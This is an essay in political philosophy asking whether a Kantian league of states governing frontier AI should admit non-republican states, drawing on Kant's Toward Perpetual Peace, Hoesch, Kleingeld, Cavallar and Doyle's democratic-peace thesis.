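# Whether a Kantian federation for AI governance can include non-republican states

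## Kant's league of states and what he meant by a republic

States that want common rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, have to decide whether authoritarian states should help make them. This question had come up by September 2023, when the British government was still deciding whom to invite to an international summit on AI governance. Project Syndicate's *Whose AI Revolution?* described whether to invite China as the biggest decision left. The alternative was a more exclusive meeting built around the G7, a group of large, rich democracies.

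Debates about membership in international bodies often draw on Immanuel Kant's essay *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant proposed to end war through a voluntary league of "free states", and he also wanted every state to have a republican constitution. He never says outright how the two demands fit together, and scholars still dispute whether "free" means republican or merely independent, so both sides of the membership debate can cite him. Luigi Caranti, in *The Kantian Federation*, counts the League of Nations and the United Nations among the institutions that Kant's plea for a federation inspired, and the United Nations includes nearly every state. Political scientists who hold that democracies do not fight one another start from the same essay, but their reading points towards a union of democracies. *Conceptualizing China Within the Kantian Peace* (2013), however, challenges the view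 that only nations with a "Europeanized" culture can secure such a peace.

### The articles of perpetual peace

Kant gave his essay the form of an eighteenth-century peace treaty, with preliminary articles, definitive articles and a secret one. He wants to end the international state of nature, in which states have no common law or judge above them. He considers this a state of war even when nobody is fighting. For Kant, a neighbour who shares no law with me already injures me, because I have no assurance that I will be safe from him. I may therefore require him either to enter a legal order with me or to leave my neighbourhood. Kant's general principle is that all who can affect one another must live under some civil constitution.

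States in contact with each other are in a similar position. Each is the judge in its own case and can pursue a claim against another only by going to war, which settles who is stronger but not who is right. A peace treaty ends one war, but states can always find new pretexts for another. Two years later, in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant calls this condition "wrong in the highest degree" and says that neighbouring states have an obligation to leave it (quoted in Katz 2018, *Kant's 'Bund'*).

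The six preliminary articles remove some of the causes of war before any league exists:

1. No state may sign a peace while secretly reserving a ground for the next war. France and Prussia had done so at Basel in 1795, as Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, points out.
2. No state may acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift.
3. States must in time abolish standing armies.
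4. No state may run up debt for its external affairs.
5. No state may forcibly interfere in the constitution and government of another.
6. No state at war may use methods, such as assassination, poisoning or incitement to treason, that would make trust impossible once peace returned.

Kant wants states to obey the first, fifth and sixth articles immediately. He lets them delay obeying the other three if haste would defeat the purpose, but not indefinitely.

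The fifth article, which prohibits one state from interfering in another, matters most for membership. Kant rejects the likeliest justification for interference, that the second state's conduct is a scandal to the subjects of the first. He argues that a people living lawlessly sets a bad example, which warns its neighbours but does not injure them. Caranti takes the scandal to include injustice by rulers that stirs sympathy in other countries for the victims, and even then the prohibition holds. Kant makes one exception. If a state has split into two parts that each claim the whole, an outsider may help one of them, because the state has dissolved into anarchy. Otherwise, interference violates the rights of an independent people and makes every other state's independence less secure.

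Caranti draws two consequences from the rule against intervention. Republics may not go on crusade against despotisms, and they may not intervene against a functioning state even if it commits atrocities on a scale that could justify military action under the modern doctrine of a responsibility to protect. Many readers will find the second consequence hard to accept. But the rule had already appeared in the French constitution of 1793, and Caranti cites Domenico Losurdo's view that it was meant partly to protect the new republic from monarchies that wanted to restore the old regime. Whatever entry rule Kant's league has, its members may not use force to make other states eligible.

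The three definitive articles set out the permanent conditions of peace. The civil constitution of every state must be republican, the law of nations must rest on a federation of free states, and foreigners must have a limited right of hospitality. A stranger may present himself and ask for admission without being treated as an enemy, but the host may turn him away if it can do so without causing his death. Kant aimed this last article chiefly at the European trading powers, which he believed made no distinction between visiting a country and conquering it. He thought China and Japan were wise to keep such visitors at a distance.

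Kant does not settle on an order in which states should meet these conditions, and Kleingeld traces how his view changed. In 1784 he thought that no state could perfect its constitution until states had put their external relations under law. By 1793 he had reversed the order, and in 1795 he made each depend on the other. He therefore never says that the league must wait until all states are republics, a requirement under which the problem of non-republican members could hardly arise.

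### What makes a state a republic

Kant derives the republican constitution from the idea of an original contract, a test of whether a whole people could have agreed to the laws it lives under. He bases it on three principles. The first is the freedom of the members of society as human beings, which means they need obey only laws they could have consented to. This is a standard for judging laws and does not yet give anyone a vote. The second is the dependence of everyone, as a subject, on a single common legislation, so that nobody stands outside the law. The third is equality among citizens, which means that nobody can bind another by a law without being bound by it too.

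Kant applies the test to hereditary nobility, for example. Birth does not guarantee merit, so a people making an original contract would never agree to rank by birth. He accepts rank that belongs to an office and ends when the holder leaves it.

Kant also requires that government be representative and that the executive be separate from the legislature. In Kleingeld's summary, citizens enact the laws through their representatives, the courts are also a separate branch, and no one owns the territory or the offices of state as private property.

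Kant's argument that republics are reluctant to go to war rests largely on the need for their citizens' consent. Citizens would have to fight the war, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt, so they will hesitate. A ruler who owns his state gives up none of his banquets or hunting parties, and can go to war for trivial reasons and leave his diplomats to make it look respectable. Caranti calls this argument probabilistic. It also depends on citizens doing the fighting themselves, because they have less to fear from a war if they hire professionals. This gives Kant's ban on standing armies a further purpose. Kleingeld reports that it is too strong to claim that republics are reluctant to go to war in general, since democracies have proved no less prone to war with non-democracies than non-democracies are with each other.

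Readers most easily misunderstand Kant's use of the word "democracy". He classifies states in two ways. The first is by who holds sovereign power: one person (autocracy), a nobility (aristocracy) or the whole people (democracy). The second is by how the sovereign uses that power, which is either republican or despotic. Rule is despotic, in his sense, when the same person or body makes the laws and carries them out, so that the ruler treats the public will as a private one. Kant thinks that how a state is governed matters more to its people than who is sovereign.

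Kant uses "democracy" to mean direct rule by the assembled people, which he holds is necessarily despotic. In the translation that Katz uses, his reason is that "all, who are nevertheless not all, decide": the assembly acts in everyone's name against a person who does not agree, so the general will contradicts itself. Jonathan Bennett, in a note to his modernised English version, observes that Kant needed to show that lawmaking and execution lie in the same hands, and that the talk of "all" against "all but one" hides this point. The missing step is that when an assembly both passes a law and condemns a particular citizen under it, no separate body can check whether the law covers the case. Kant himself compares the two functions to the premises of a syllogism. "All men are mortal" does not establish that Hannibal is a man, and likewise a legislator who lays down a general rule should not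 also decide how it applies.

An autocrat, by contrast, can at least govern in the spirit of a representative system. Kant's example is Frederick II of Prussia, who at least *said* he was merely the first servant of the state. Kant thinks that the fewer the rulers, the better a state's chances of becoming a full republic through gradual reform. This is easiest for a monarchy and harder for an aristocracy, and a direct democracy can become a republic only by violent revolution.

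A monarch's good intentions do not make his state a republic. In a footnote, Kant warns that good government proves nothing about the form of government. Titus and Marcus Aurelius governed Rome well, but their successors were Domitian and Commodus, and he argues that a good constitution would have kept these two out because their unfitness was known in time. Frederick's kingdom could therefore be republican in manner and still have a defective constitution. Because Kant allows for degrees of republicanism, it is difficult to make being "republican" a test for entry.

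His republic also falls short of a modern democracy. *Theory and Practice* (1793) lists the citizen's independence as a co-legislator alongside freedom and equality, but most people do not qualify as independent. The *Metaphysics of Morals* divides citizens into active ones, who vote, and passive ones, who do not. The passive citizens include all women, apprentices, domestic servants and labourers who hire themselves out, such as a man who chops wood in someone else's yard. They keep their freedom and equality as human beings under the law. Kant adds that the laws must allow people to work their way up to active citizenship, but he does not explain how a woman could do so. A state with a small electorate of propertied men could therefore count as a republic. However, Kant also wants citizens to consent to a war before it starts, which is more than many modern democracies provide. A present-day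 state with elections, a representative legislature and a separate executive comes close to what he called a republic, but not to what he called a democracy.

### A league and a state of states

Kant distinguishes two ways states could leave the state of nature. In a league (*Völkerbund*), they join voluntarily, and the union keeps the peace without power to coerce its members. In a state of states (*Völkerstaat*), they submit to common laws that a federal authority enforces. The *Metaphysics of Morals*, in the passages Katz quotes, describes the league as an alliance without sovereign authority, which members can renounce at any time and so must renew from time to time. Kant expressly contrasts it with the American union.

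Kant recommends a league of states, but his reasons have puzzled readers from the beginning. In his 1795 essay, he writes that, according to reason, states should give up their lawless freedom as individuals do, accept public laws and form a growing state of peoples that would eventually include everyone. But because states do not want this, he settles for a "negative surrogate", a league that holds back hostility but never removes the threat that it will break out again. He seems to be weakening the demands of right to fit what states will accept, though elsewhere he attacks people who do this.

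Pauline Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that Kant keeps the state of states as the final goal and objects only to reaching it by force. People who force a neighbour out of the state of nature and into a common state destroy no legal order, because none existed, and Kant thinks even a bad legal order is better than none. States, however, already have an internal legal order, which is why Kant says, cryptically, that they have "outgrown" the compulsion by which others would bring them under a wider one. If states had a right to force each other into a union, the strongest would set its terms, and the union might destroy republican institutions that a weaker member had already established.

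Kleingeld's deeper reason for not forcing states into a union is self-legislation. If the risk to freedom were the only reason, a group of rights-respecting republics could force a brutal despotism into their union and justify it by the freedom its people had gained, which Kant does not allow. A state is a union of individuals under laws that, ideally, they give themselves, and forcing it into a larger union disregards their right to decide. This applies to despotisms too, because a people may want to be rid of its despot without wanting to join this particular union on these particular terms. In her 2006 essay, Kleingeld compares the case to a government that frees a woman from an abusive husband and immediately marries her to a better man.

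Kant's published sentence on this point is very short, but his drafts support Kleingeld's reading. There he says that states may resist outside coercion "because within them public law has already been established". Her argument is still hard to apply to a despotism in which the people give themselves no laws, because the will that coercion overrides there is in the first place the ruler's. Kleingeld can show that outsiders must not decide for the people, but not that the despot's refusal is the people's own decision. History gives her some support, since many of the populations that revolutionary France "liberated" were unwilling.

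The ban on force also applies to joining the league. Kleingeld says that states have a duty to join, but that nobody may force them to. This does not mean the league must admit every state that applies. The dispute over non-republican members is about when the league's members may keep a state out, which the ban on force does not address.

Caranti also finds the moral argument for the league the strongest, but he thinks that a state that gives up exclusive control over the use of force towards outsiders is no longer sovereign. He therefore doubts that states could move from league to federation without violating the rights of citizens who oppose the change. Kleingeld argues that Kant still wanted a federation with coercive powers in his 1784 essay and later retreated from that position, while Katz sees no need to suppose that he changed his mind. Both agree that the league Kant describes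 in 1795 is voluntary.

### Gentz's objection

In 1800 the Prussian political writer Friedrich Gentz questioned what the league would add if nobody could enforce its terms. He argued that a free treaty among states lasts only as long as no signatory has both the will and the power to break it, and that under those conditions there would be peace anyway. The states that join are the ones that were not going to attack, and a state that changes its mind can leave, as several left the League of Nations in the 1930s.

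Kleingeld concedes that Kant says very little about how his league would work. She finds the beginnings of an answer in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where he describes a standing congress to which states bring their complaints and submit their conflicts for arbitration. Without such a body, two states in a quarrel have to find their own mediator, and they may not look for one. She adds that a league's failures are easier to see than its successes, because the wars it prevents or shortens leave little trace. Even postponing a war is useful, since Kant expected periods without war to free money and attention for reform at home, and expected reformed states to be more peaceful.

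This is a good answer for quarrels that both sides would rather settle than fight over. It is much weaker against a strong state that has decided to break its word, as Kant admits when he speaks of the constant threat of an outbreak. Kleingeld shifts the burden of proof to the sceptics but does not supply the count of prevented wars that would settle the matter.

### What an AI regime would do

Gentz's objection applies to any agreement among sovereign states about AI. An AI regime is a standing agreement or institution through which states jointly limit the dangers of advanced AI. One of the more detailed designs is in Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Members would cap the computation anyone may use to train a system, track the specialised chips used for training, and prohibit research that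 leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across cognitive tasks. Because the parties do not trust each other, the plan relies heavily on verification, which means checking by inspection or technical means that each state keeps to the agreement. Scher and colleagues believe these measures would work if states adopted them today, but acknowledge that the political will is missing. Membership is contentious because a state outside the agreement could go on training systems that members have given up, while a state inside it could cheat. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen international AI instruments and institutions and found two approaches to membership. Some bring together states that share values, accepting fewer members for the sake of cohesion, while others admit any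 sovereign state and accept thinner common norms. Proposals for future institutions differ in the same way. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours having a coalition of democratic countries govern the first project to build artificial general intelligence, while *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives the United Nations the central role.

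## The argument that only republics may belong

Many commentators assume that Kant's league admits only republics. Hoesch (2012), in *Lässt Kants Völkerbund als Mitgliedsstaaten nur Republiken zu?*, lists six who offer no separate proof, apparently because they think the restriction obviously follows from Kant's writings. Hoesch rejects this reading, but he presents the case for it more fully than most of its supporters and separates two claims that are easy to confuse.

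According to the legal thesis, the league's own principles make republican government a condition of membership. Its supporters derive this condition from how international law could work at all without coercion. The historical thesis is a prediction that only republics will most likely be willing to join voluntarily, so the league will consist of republics even if no rule excludes other states.

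Because both theses end in a league of republics, evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for the other. If a despot applies to join, the league must refuse him under the legal thesis. Under the historical thesis, his application is unexpected, but the league's principles don't require the members to turn him away. Anyone who wants to exclude a willing state therefore needs the legal thesis, which is much harder to prove.

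### What the articles say

Hoesch knows of only two scholars, Otfried Höffe and Reinhard Brandt, who have looked for a passage proving that only republics may belong. They rely on the second definitive article, in which Kant calls for a federalism of "free states". They argue that in the usage familiar to Kant, the members of a federation keep their full sovereignty by definition, so "free" would add nothing if it only meant "sovereign", and that Kant does not usually waste words. They conclude that "free states" are states whose people have the freedom described in the first definitive article, the freedom of the members of a society, which only a republican constitution guarantees.

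Hoesch replies that "federalism" had no settled meaning at the time, so Kant had good reason to make clear that the members stay sovereign. Kant may also have used a redundant word. Later in the same article, Kant writes of a "free federalism", where "free" describes the union and can hardly refer to its members' constitutions.

Kant keeps "perpetual" in his title even though he remarks in the first preliminary article that it adds nothing to "peace", since a peace that leaves grounds for the next war is only a truce. He might therefore have used "free" redundantly too. Höffe and Brandt could answer that he commented on the redundancy of "perpetual" but made no comment on "free". However, when he explains the league's purpose, he says that it secures the freedom of each member state without subjecting any of them to coercive laws, and freedom here means independence from other states. The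 word "free" is compatible with the republics-only reading but does not establish it.

Most supporters seem to rely instead on where Kant puts the article on republics. It comes first, in a section of articles for perpetual peace *among* states. A constitution is an internal matter, so the article is probably there because a republican constitution contributes to peace abroad. Kant also seems to say that only a republican constitution can lead to perpetual peace, and it would be odd to make this point in one article and ignore it in the next. Supporters therefore read the articles as chronological steps, in which states first become republics and then form a league.

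Kersting (2009) argues in *The Civil Constitution in Every State Shall Be a Republican One* that the preliminary articles rest on experience and can bring about only an absence of war, which is still a state of nature. A real peace needs principles of right, which the definitive articles supply. If a republican constitution is one of those principles, a league that includes despotisms seems to lack part of what makes peace more than a truce.

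Hoesch thinks that Kant's remark about the "only" constitution can also mean that at least one state must become a republic before peace can begin, since Kant later imagines a single powerful republic as the centre of the league. Reading the articles as a timetable would also make foreigners wait for the right to visit, which the third article grants, until the league was complete, and Kant nowhere suggests this. As Kleingeld shows, by 1795 Kant thought that good constitutions and lawful external relations depended on each other. It makes more sense to read the three articles as joint conditions of a finished peace. The republics-only reading is right that a finished peace requires every state to be a republic, but it does not follow that a state must be one on the day it joins.

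Kant comes closer to stating such a requirement in *Theory and Practice* (1793), where he argues that peace will come from self-interest rather than moral motives. For this to happen, every state must first organise itself so that the decisive vote on war belongs to the people, who pay for it, rather than to the head of state, who pays nothing. Each republic may then reasonably hope that others will help it build a legal community of states.

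Hoesch gives three reasons not to rest the legal thesis on this passage:

- Kant is explaining how peace might come about in history, so the passage directly supports only the historical thesis.
- He may be thinking of a state of states, which he also discusses there. If both kinds of union need republics, republican government is not what distinguishes the league.
- He had not yet worked out his theory of international law.

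The last reason is the least persuasive, since Kant repeats in 1795 that every state should be a republic. But the first reason alone shows that he was not setting a condition for joining the federation.

### A league without force

If the wording does not settle the matter, supporters of the republics-only reading have to show that the league would fail if it admitted other states. They argue that because the league cannot coerce its members, something within each state must keep it at peace. Kant's argument that citizens will hesitate to consent to war seems to provide that restraint.

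Hoesch notes that Kant makes this requirement stricter in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Citizens must consent, through their representatives, to each declaration of war, so they cannot hand the decision to a ruler in advance. A despot needs nobody's consent and uses his soldiers as tools. Kant compares him to a smith who takes glowing iron out of the coals with tongs instead of his hands. On this view, the other members could never rely on such a ruler, and the league could at most be a defensive alliance against him.

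Hoesch answers that Kant's claims about republics are too weak to support this argument. Citizens voting on a war could still approve one of aggression if they expected to gain much and lose little. Kant does not propose a constitutional ban on such wars, like the one in Article 26 of Germany's present constitution. Hoesch examines three passages in which Kant might seem to go further. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant describes republics as unable to harm one another by force, but he is describing a future he hopes for, in which war is no longer profitable. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he writes that a republican constitution avoids aggressive war on principle, but he doesn't say whether the principle has exceptions. He also writes that an ideal republic would end all war, but adds that no actual republic can live up to the ideal.

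The argument also fits badly with Kant's account of the state of nature. He holds that people without a common judge are never safe from one another, however good-natured and law-loving we imagine them to be, because each does what seems right to him. He explicitly applies this to states. Two peaceful republics can sincerely disagree about where their border runs and have no court to settle it. Hoesch concludes that anyone who thinks the league works only because its members are republics makes Kant contradict himself for no good reason.

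I find this a convincing objection to the claim that limiting membership to republics solves the problem of the state of nature, but it does not refute a more modest claim.

Kant claimed that the league would hold hostility back, not that it would remove the danger of war, and governments that need their citizens' consent should break the peace less often. This is a reason to prefer republics as members, but not yet a reason to refuse all other states, because the league also has to consider what a despot would do if left outside. A league of only republics is also especially open to Gentz's objection that its members were not going to attack anyway.

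### Doyle's separate peace

The political scientist Michael Doyle gave the republics-only reading its best-known modern form. In *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (1983), he takes Kant's league to be a "pacific union" of liberal republics that grows as more states become liberal. On his reading, wars between liberal and non-liberal states end only when every state is liberal.

Doyle finds three sources of this peace in Kant. The first is the caution of governments that need their citizens' consent. Caution cannot be the whole explanation, because liberal states have fought many wars against non-liberal ones, as France did in Algeria, Britain in China and the United States in Mexico. The second source is respect. Republics rest on consent, and they presume that other republics do too and deserve accommodation. Free speech helps by giving each public an accurate picture of political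 life in the other country. The third source is commerce, which gives liberal states a material interest in each other's welfare. Doyle also suggests a source that Kant does not mention. Leaders in liberal democracies regularly leave office, so personal hatreds between them do not last.

Because it includes respect, this argument supports restricting membership better than consent to war alone does. Cavallar (2001) objects in *Kantian perspectives on democratic peace* that the burdens of war Kant lists are the same whoever the enemy is. They therefore cannot explain why republics would be peaceful only towards each other. Respect can explain this, because it depends on what both governments are like. Doyle wrote in 1986, as quoted by Cavallar, that non-liberal states "do not rest on free consent". If Doyle is right, a despot who joined the league would not receive the trust that its other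 members give one another.

However, states do not apply to join Doyle's union. They enter it by becoming liberal and staying at peace with the other members. Doyle presumes that Kant saw no need for an organisation and had in mind something like a non-aggression pact. Liberal states, he writes, have behaved as if they had signed such a treaty, though they never did. His account identifies which states can be expected to keep the peace with each other, but it does not settle whether an actual organisation should exclude other states.

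Doyle also explains how the union could grow. On his reading of Kant, rivalry between states favours republics. A ruler who faces foreign threats needs taxes and political support, and gives his subjects representation in exchange. Wade Huntley's *Kant's Third Image* (1996) likewise emphasises that international competition pushes states to become republics. This would help the historical thesis, since more states would become eligible to join without anyone forcing them to change. But Doyle admits that constant preparation for war can also bring soldiers to power, and that the states most affected by war have not been liberal republics.

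Doyle argues in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs, Part 2* that the restraint, commerce and respect for rights that keep liberal states at peace with one another can provoke conflict with non-liberal states. A shorter restatement on the Nobel Prize website, *Liberal internationalism*, likewise describes liberal states as peaceful but "also prone to make war". A league that admitted only liberal states could not settle such conflicts among its members, because the non-liberal states would be outside it.

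### The evidence that democracies rarely fight each other

Doyle tested the separate peace by comparing a list of liberal regimes with a list of wars. To count as liberal, a state needed a market economy with private property, independence from other states, legal rights for its citizens and a representative government. The legislature needed an effective role in policy. The government had to control the army and foreign affairs and have lasted at least three years. At least 30 per cent of men had to have the vote or be able to earn it, for example by becoming householders. Women had to gain the vote within a generation of demanding it.

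Doyle counted three liberal regimes in the eighteenth century, eight between 1800 and 1850, 13 between 1850 and 1900, 29 between 1900 and 1945, and 49 after 1945 (excluding small states). He used Melvin Small and J. David Singer's list of wars from 1816 to 1980. He found that no two securely established liberal states had fought each other.

Doyle discusses some apparent exceptions. Peru and Ecuador fought each other, but within three years of becoming liberal. Lebanon seems to have sent jets into Israel at the start of the 1967 war, but took no further part. Imperial Germany is harder to classify. It had an elected parliament and largely respected its citizens' legal rights, but the emperor controlled the army and strongly influenced foreign policy, so he counts it as non-liberal in foreign affairs. Doyle's test also leaves out civil wars and covert operations, such as the American campaign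 against Chile's elected government in the early 1970s.

Doyle considers other explanations for the pattern. A dominant power might have kept the peace, but liberal states also stayed at peace between the world wars, when no power dominated. Similar governments might simply get along, but communist states fought each other in East Asia. Chance is harder to rule out in the early period. Doyle acknowledges that war between any two states in a given year is unlikely, and eight regimes make at most 28 pairs, some of them far apart. The period after 1945 is more informative because it has many more pairs.

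In 1988 the political scientist Jack Levy called the absence of war between democracies "as close as anything we have to an empirical law" in international relations. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain away this pattern only if it were 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. By their measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. This result makes it difficult to dismiss the pattern as a side effect of something else, but does not show which feature of democracies produces it.

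The definitions remain a weak point because, as Cavallar warns, scholars can define "liberal" and "war" in ways that exclude awkward cases. He also reports the view of Ernst-Otto Czempiel, a German political scientist, that no nineteenth-century democracy gave its citizens the say over war that Kant wanted. The evidence therefore concerns modern liberal states, and applying it to Kant's republics requires a further argument.

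Even if we accept the pattern, it gives little support to a rule that admits only republics. The studies compare pairs of states according to how they are governed. To learn whether a league should admit despotisms, we would need to compare despotisms inside a common institution with similar ones outside it, and neither study does this. Both also measure war rather than whether states keep the terms of a treaty. The finding also poses a problem for the republics-only reading, because if liberal states have kept the peace with each other for so long without a league, they need one least.

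### Whether a despot can commit his people

If despotic governments lack the standing to join, the legal thesis does not depend on evidence about war. Patrick Capps and Julian Rivers defend a version of it in *Kant's Concept of International Law* (2010), arguing that Kant's concept of law allows the international legal order to take only one form, a non-coercive confederation of republican states.

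Tesón (1992), in *The Kantian Theory of International Law*, argues that international law and justice within states are fundamentally connected, and that unrepresentative governments lack the standing to bind their people. An agent who signs a contract for someone else binds that person only if that person authorised him, and a people without representation has not authorised its ruler. A league is an agreement between peoples, so a despot who signs it commits only himself.

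This argument has roots in Kant's own time. A year after *Toward Perpetual Peace* appeared, Schlegel's *Essay on the Concept of Republicanism* called despotism a "quasi-state", a degenerate form of the state in which a private will replaces the general will. If republics were the only full states, a federation of states would by definition consist of republics. But Schlegel did not draw that conclusion. He thought despotism still had enough in common with a state to contain the germs of a genuine one, and that it gradually brought republicanism about.

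Kant also limits what a ruler may do with his country, because he regards a state as a society of people and not a piece of property. A king who inherits a second country therefore becomes its ruler but not its owner. This gives Tesón some support, because a ruler who does not own his people cannot hand them over by treaty. But a ruler who promises not to attack his neighbours is not handing anyone over, and his people usually benefit from the promise.

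If no despot could bind his people, peace treaties would not bind despotisms either. Kant cannot have believed this, since his ban on secret reservations in peace treaties applies at once, even to states that are not yet republics. The Treaty of Basel was between a republic and a king.

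## The argument that any state may belong

On the open-membership reading, Kant's league admits any state willing to join, whatever its constitution. If a king can bind his country to a peace treaty, he should also be able to bind it to a league whose purpose is peace. Hoesch and Cavallar defend this reading, and Cavallar builds on work by John MacMillan and Andrew Hurrell. Its defenders have to show more than that republics may not attack or coerce despotisms, because a league could leave despotisms in peace and still refuse to admit them.

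### What Kant writes about the members

Kant never limits the league to republics. This omission proves little by itself, but Hoesch points to a passage where it is surprising. In the second definitive article, Kant has a state ask what its trust in its own rights could rest on when no supreme lawgiver secures them. He answers that it could rest on the free federation itself, and he does not mention constitutions. If he had thought that the league works because its members are republics, we would expect him to say so here.

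When Kant discusses international law, he writes of "states" or "peoples". Hoesch knows of two exceptions concerning the league, and he thinks both count against the reading that only republics may join.

The first is Kant's account of how the league might begin. If by good fortune a powerful and enlightened people forms a republic, other states can gather around it, and the union will gradually spread. Kant was probably thinking of France. Hoesch notes that Kant requires only the founder to be a republic and calls the later members simply "states". Two years earlier, in *Theory and Practice*, Kant had wanted every state to become a republic first, and Hoesch concludes that Kant has now withdrawn that demand. Cavallar, more cautiously, thinks the passage leaves open whether the other members must resemble the first. This seems the safer view, since a few pages earlier Kant still calls for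 every state to become a republic.

The second exception is much better evidence. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant calls the league a permanent congress of states and writes that every neighbouring state remains free to join it. His word for "free" is *unbenommen*, which means roughly that nobody may deny a state this option. The philosopher Ludwig Siep infers from the word that Kant imposes only a loose duty to join. Hoesch disagrees, because Kant elsewhere treats joining as a strict duty. Hoesch reads the word as a limit on the league, which may neither force a neighbour to join nor turn it away.

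Kant mentions only neighbours here, but in a passage of *Toward Perpetual Peace* that Kleingeld quotes, he writes of a state uniting with "neighboring or also distant states". Supporters of the republics-only reading could use the same passage, because Kant asks for an internal constitution that follows pure principles of right before the union, though he asks this of the state seeking partners and not of the partners. Kleingeld also takes the passage to be about a state of states, so it is weak evidence about the league either way.

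Kant's example of the congress is the assembly of the States General at The Hague in the first half of the eighteenth century, where ministers of most European courts, and even of the smallest republics, complained of attacks on one another. Hoesch identifies this as the Grand Alliance of The Hague, formed during the War of the Spanish Succession to stop the French Bourbons from dominating Europe. Most of its members were monarchies, and Hoesch wonders which tiny republics Kant could have had in mind. Cavallar observes that Kant takes it for granted that courts and republics can sit together.

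Kant limits the comparison to the formalities of international law, and Hoesch doubts the alliance was much of a model for settling conflicts peacefully. He guesses that Kant admired its members for resisting one power's supremacy without claiming supremacy themselves. If Hoesch has identified the right assembly, it was also a military alliance against France. The example is therefore good evidence that Kant did not make membership depend on a state's constitution, but poor evidence that he wanted a league with no outsiders.

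Kant also says that members must protect one another against external attack and stay out of one another's internal disputes. In MacMillan's phrase, which Cavallar quotes, the league "penalises aggression, not regime". The ministers at The Hague were complaining about one another, so Kant expected conflicts among members as well as attacks from outside. This counts against a reply that someone who favours the republics-only reading could make, that the external attackers are the despotisms outside the league. A republican entry test also fits badly with the promise to stay out of internal affairs, because members would have to keep judging one another's constitutions after admission in case a republic turned into a despotism.

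Cavallar, following MacMillan, also argues that "free" in the phrase "free states" cannot simply mean "republican", because freedom is only one of the three principles of a republic and Kant could have written "republican" if he had meant it. Cavallar also cites Kant's definition of legal freedom as obeying only those external laws to which one could have consented, which describes sovereignty when applied to a state. However, Kant gives this definition in the article on republics, where he applies it to citizens, so Höffe and Brandt could also use it to support their reading. The word "free" remains ambiguous, and the sentence about neighbouring states is far clearer.

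### States as moral persons

Hoesch also gives a reason why Kant would leave constitutions out of the rules for membership. Kant introduces international law as law between states as moral persons. A moral person in this sense is a body that can act, answer for its actions, and have rights and duties, whether or not it is virtuous. Kant compares a state to a tree trunk with its own roots. Grafting it onto another state ends its existence as a moral person and treats it as a thing. Kant rules this out for every independent state, large or small, and makes no exception for badly governed ones.

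States can have legal relations only if each recognises the others as able to form a common will and answer for it. Hoesch argues that how a state forms its will does not matter here, just as a person's private deliberations do not matter in a legal dispute. Kant makes the same point about individuals in *The Science of Right*, the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where he says that law concerns how one person's outward actions affect another's freedom, not the purpose behind them. When a merchant buys goods, for example, it is legally irrelevant whether he makes a profit. Likewise, a republic that seizes a neighbour's land commits the same wrong as a monarchy that does so.

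Cavallar reaches a similar conclusion from equality between states, since no state may claim a right against others that it denies to them. He also points out that when Kant writes that states already have an internal legal constitution, Kant uses *rechtlich*, which means that a legal order exists, rather than *rechtmäßig*, which would mean that the order is just. Kant's description can therefore fit a despotism that has public laws, even if its legal order is unjust.

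Calling constitutions irrelevant to membership is consistent with the essay's first definitive article, which demands that states be republics. Kant distinguishes three kinds of public law: the law within a state, the law between states, and cosmopolitan law, which covers dealings with foreigners. His three definitive articles follow this division, so the demand for republics belongs to the law within each state, while the league belongs to the law between states.

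Kant warns, though, that if any one of the three lacks the right principles, it will undermine the other two and the whole system will eventually collapse. He would therefore expect a league with many despotic members to be unstable. This is a good reason to want the members to reform, but it does not settle whether to admit them before they do.

As a moral person, a state has a right not to be annexed, and it can make agreements. But it does not follow that others must accept it into their association, just as a human being, also a person, has no right to join any club they like. To defend open membership, Hoesch and Cavallar still need to explain why the league is different from a club.

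### Why a republic needs a common judge with its neighbours

Kant's view that even well-meaning states are insecure without a common judge explains this. Hoesch used that view against the republics-only reading, and it also suggests which states ought to be in the league.

Kant holds that people must form a union with everyone they cannot avoid dealing with. States may not force each other into one, but unavoidable contact makes them insecure too, and they cannot choose their neighbours. A republic therefore needs a common arbitrator with a neighbouring despotism at least as much as with a friendly republic further away.

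A club can refuse an applicant without leaving either side worse off than before. But a league that refuses a willing neighbour chooses to remain with it in what Kant regards as a state of war, which both have a duty to leave. This explains Hoesch's claim that the league may not turn neighbours away, and it is the best argument for open membership.

Kleingeld agrees that a world of republics would still need arbitration, because peoples, like individuals, can be good and just and still have prejudices they do not recognise or see a dispute only from their own side. But she uses this point to defend a state of states, which could enforce its decisions. A voluntary league can provide a judge but cannot make a state obey the judgment. If the lack of a judge is the whole problem, the league leaves much of it unsolved, whichever states belong.

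Hoesch sees this difficulty. He finds that Kant sometimes describes the league as creating a legal condition and sometimes seems to deny it. The preliminary articles do not help much. States without standing armies or war debts could probably manage without a coercive authority, but states cannot safely give up their armies until something guarantees that others will too. Hoesch guesses that working together in the league's institutions would build enough trust for the members to set up a court of arbitration, perhaps with sanctions. He thinks Kant's league resembles the United Nations more than people often assume, and that the UN's history shows the limits of Kant's idea, because the great powers have tended to use UN law for their own ends.

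Doyle's argument about mutual respect suggests that republics will trust one another more easily than they trust a despot. This supports the republics-only reading, because if the league depends on trust, it may work better for its members when all of them are republics. But such a league could arbitrate only between republics, where conflict is least likely, and not in its members' disputes with the non-republican states they have most reason to fear.

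### A league with enemies outside

Hurrell objects that unless a federation can become universal, its effect is "merely to rearrange the units within the international anarchy". A republican bloc would face all other states, still without a common judge. Cavallar adds that this would preserve the security dilemma, in which each side makes the other less safe by arming to protect itself.

Kant describes this mechanism when he explains why standing armies should be abolished. He argues that armies always ready for war lead other states to build larger ones, without limit. The cost can make peace more oppressive than a short war, so states attack to get rid of the burden. He also counts alliances, along with armies and money, among the three kinds of power that states can use in war. The states shut out of a league of republics would see a large alliance that they cannot join, even if the league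 calls itself peaceful.

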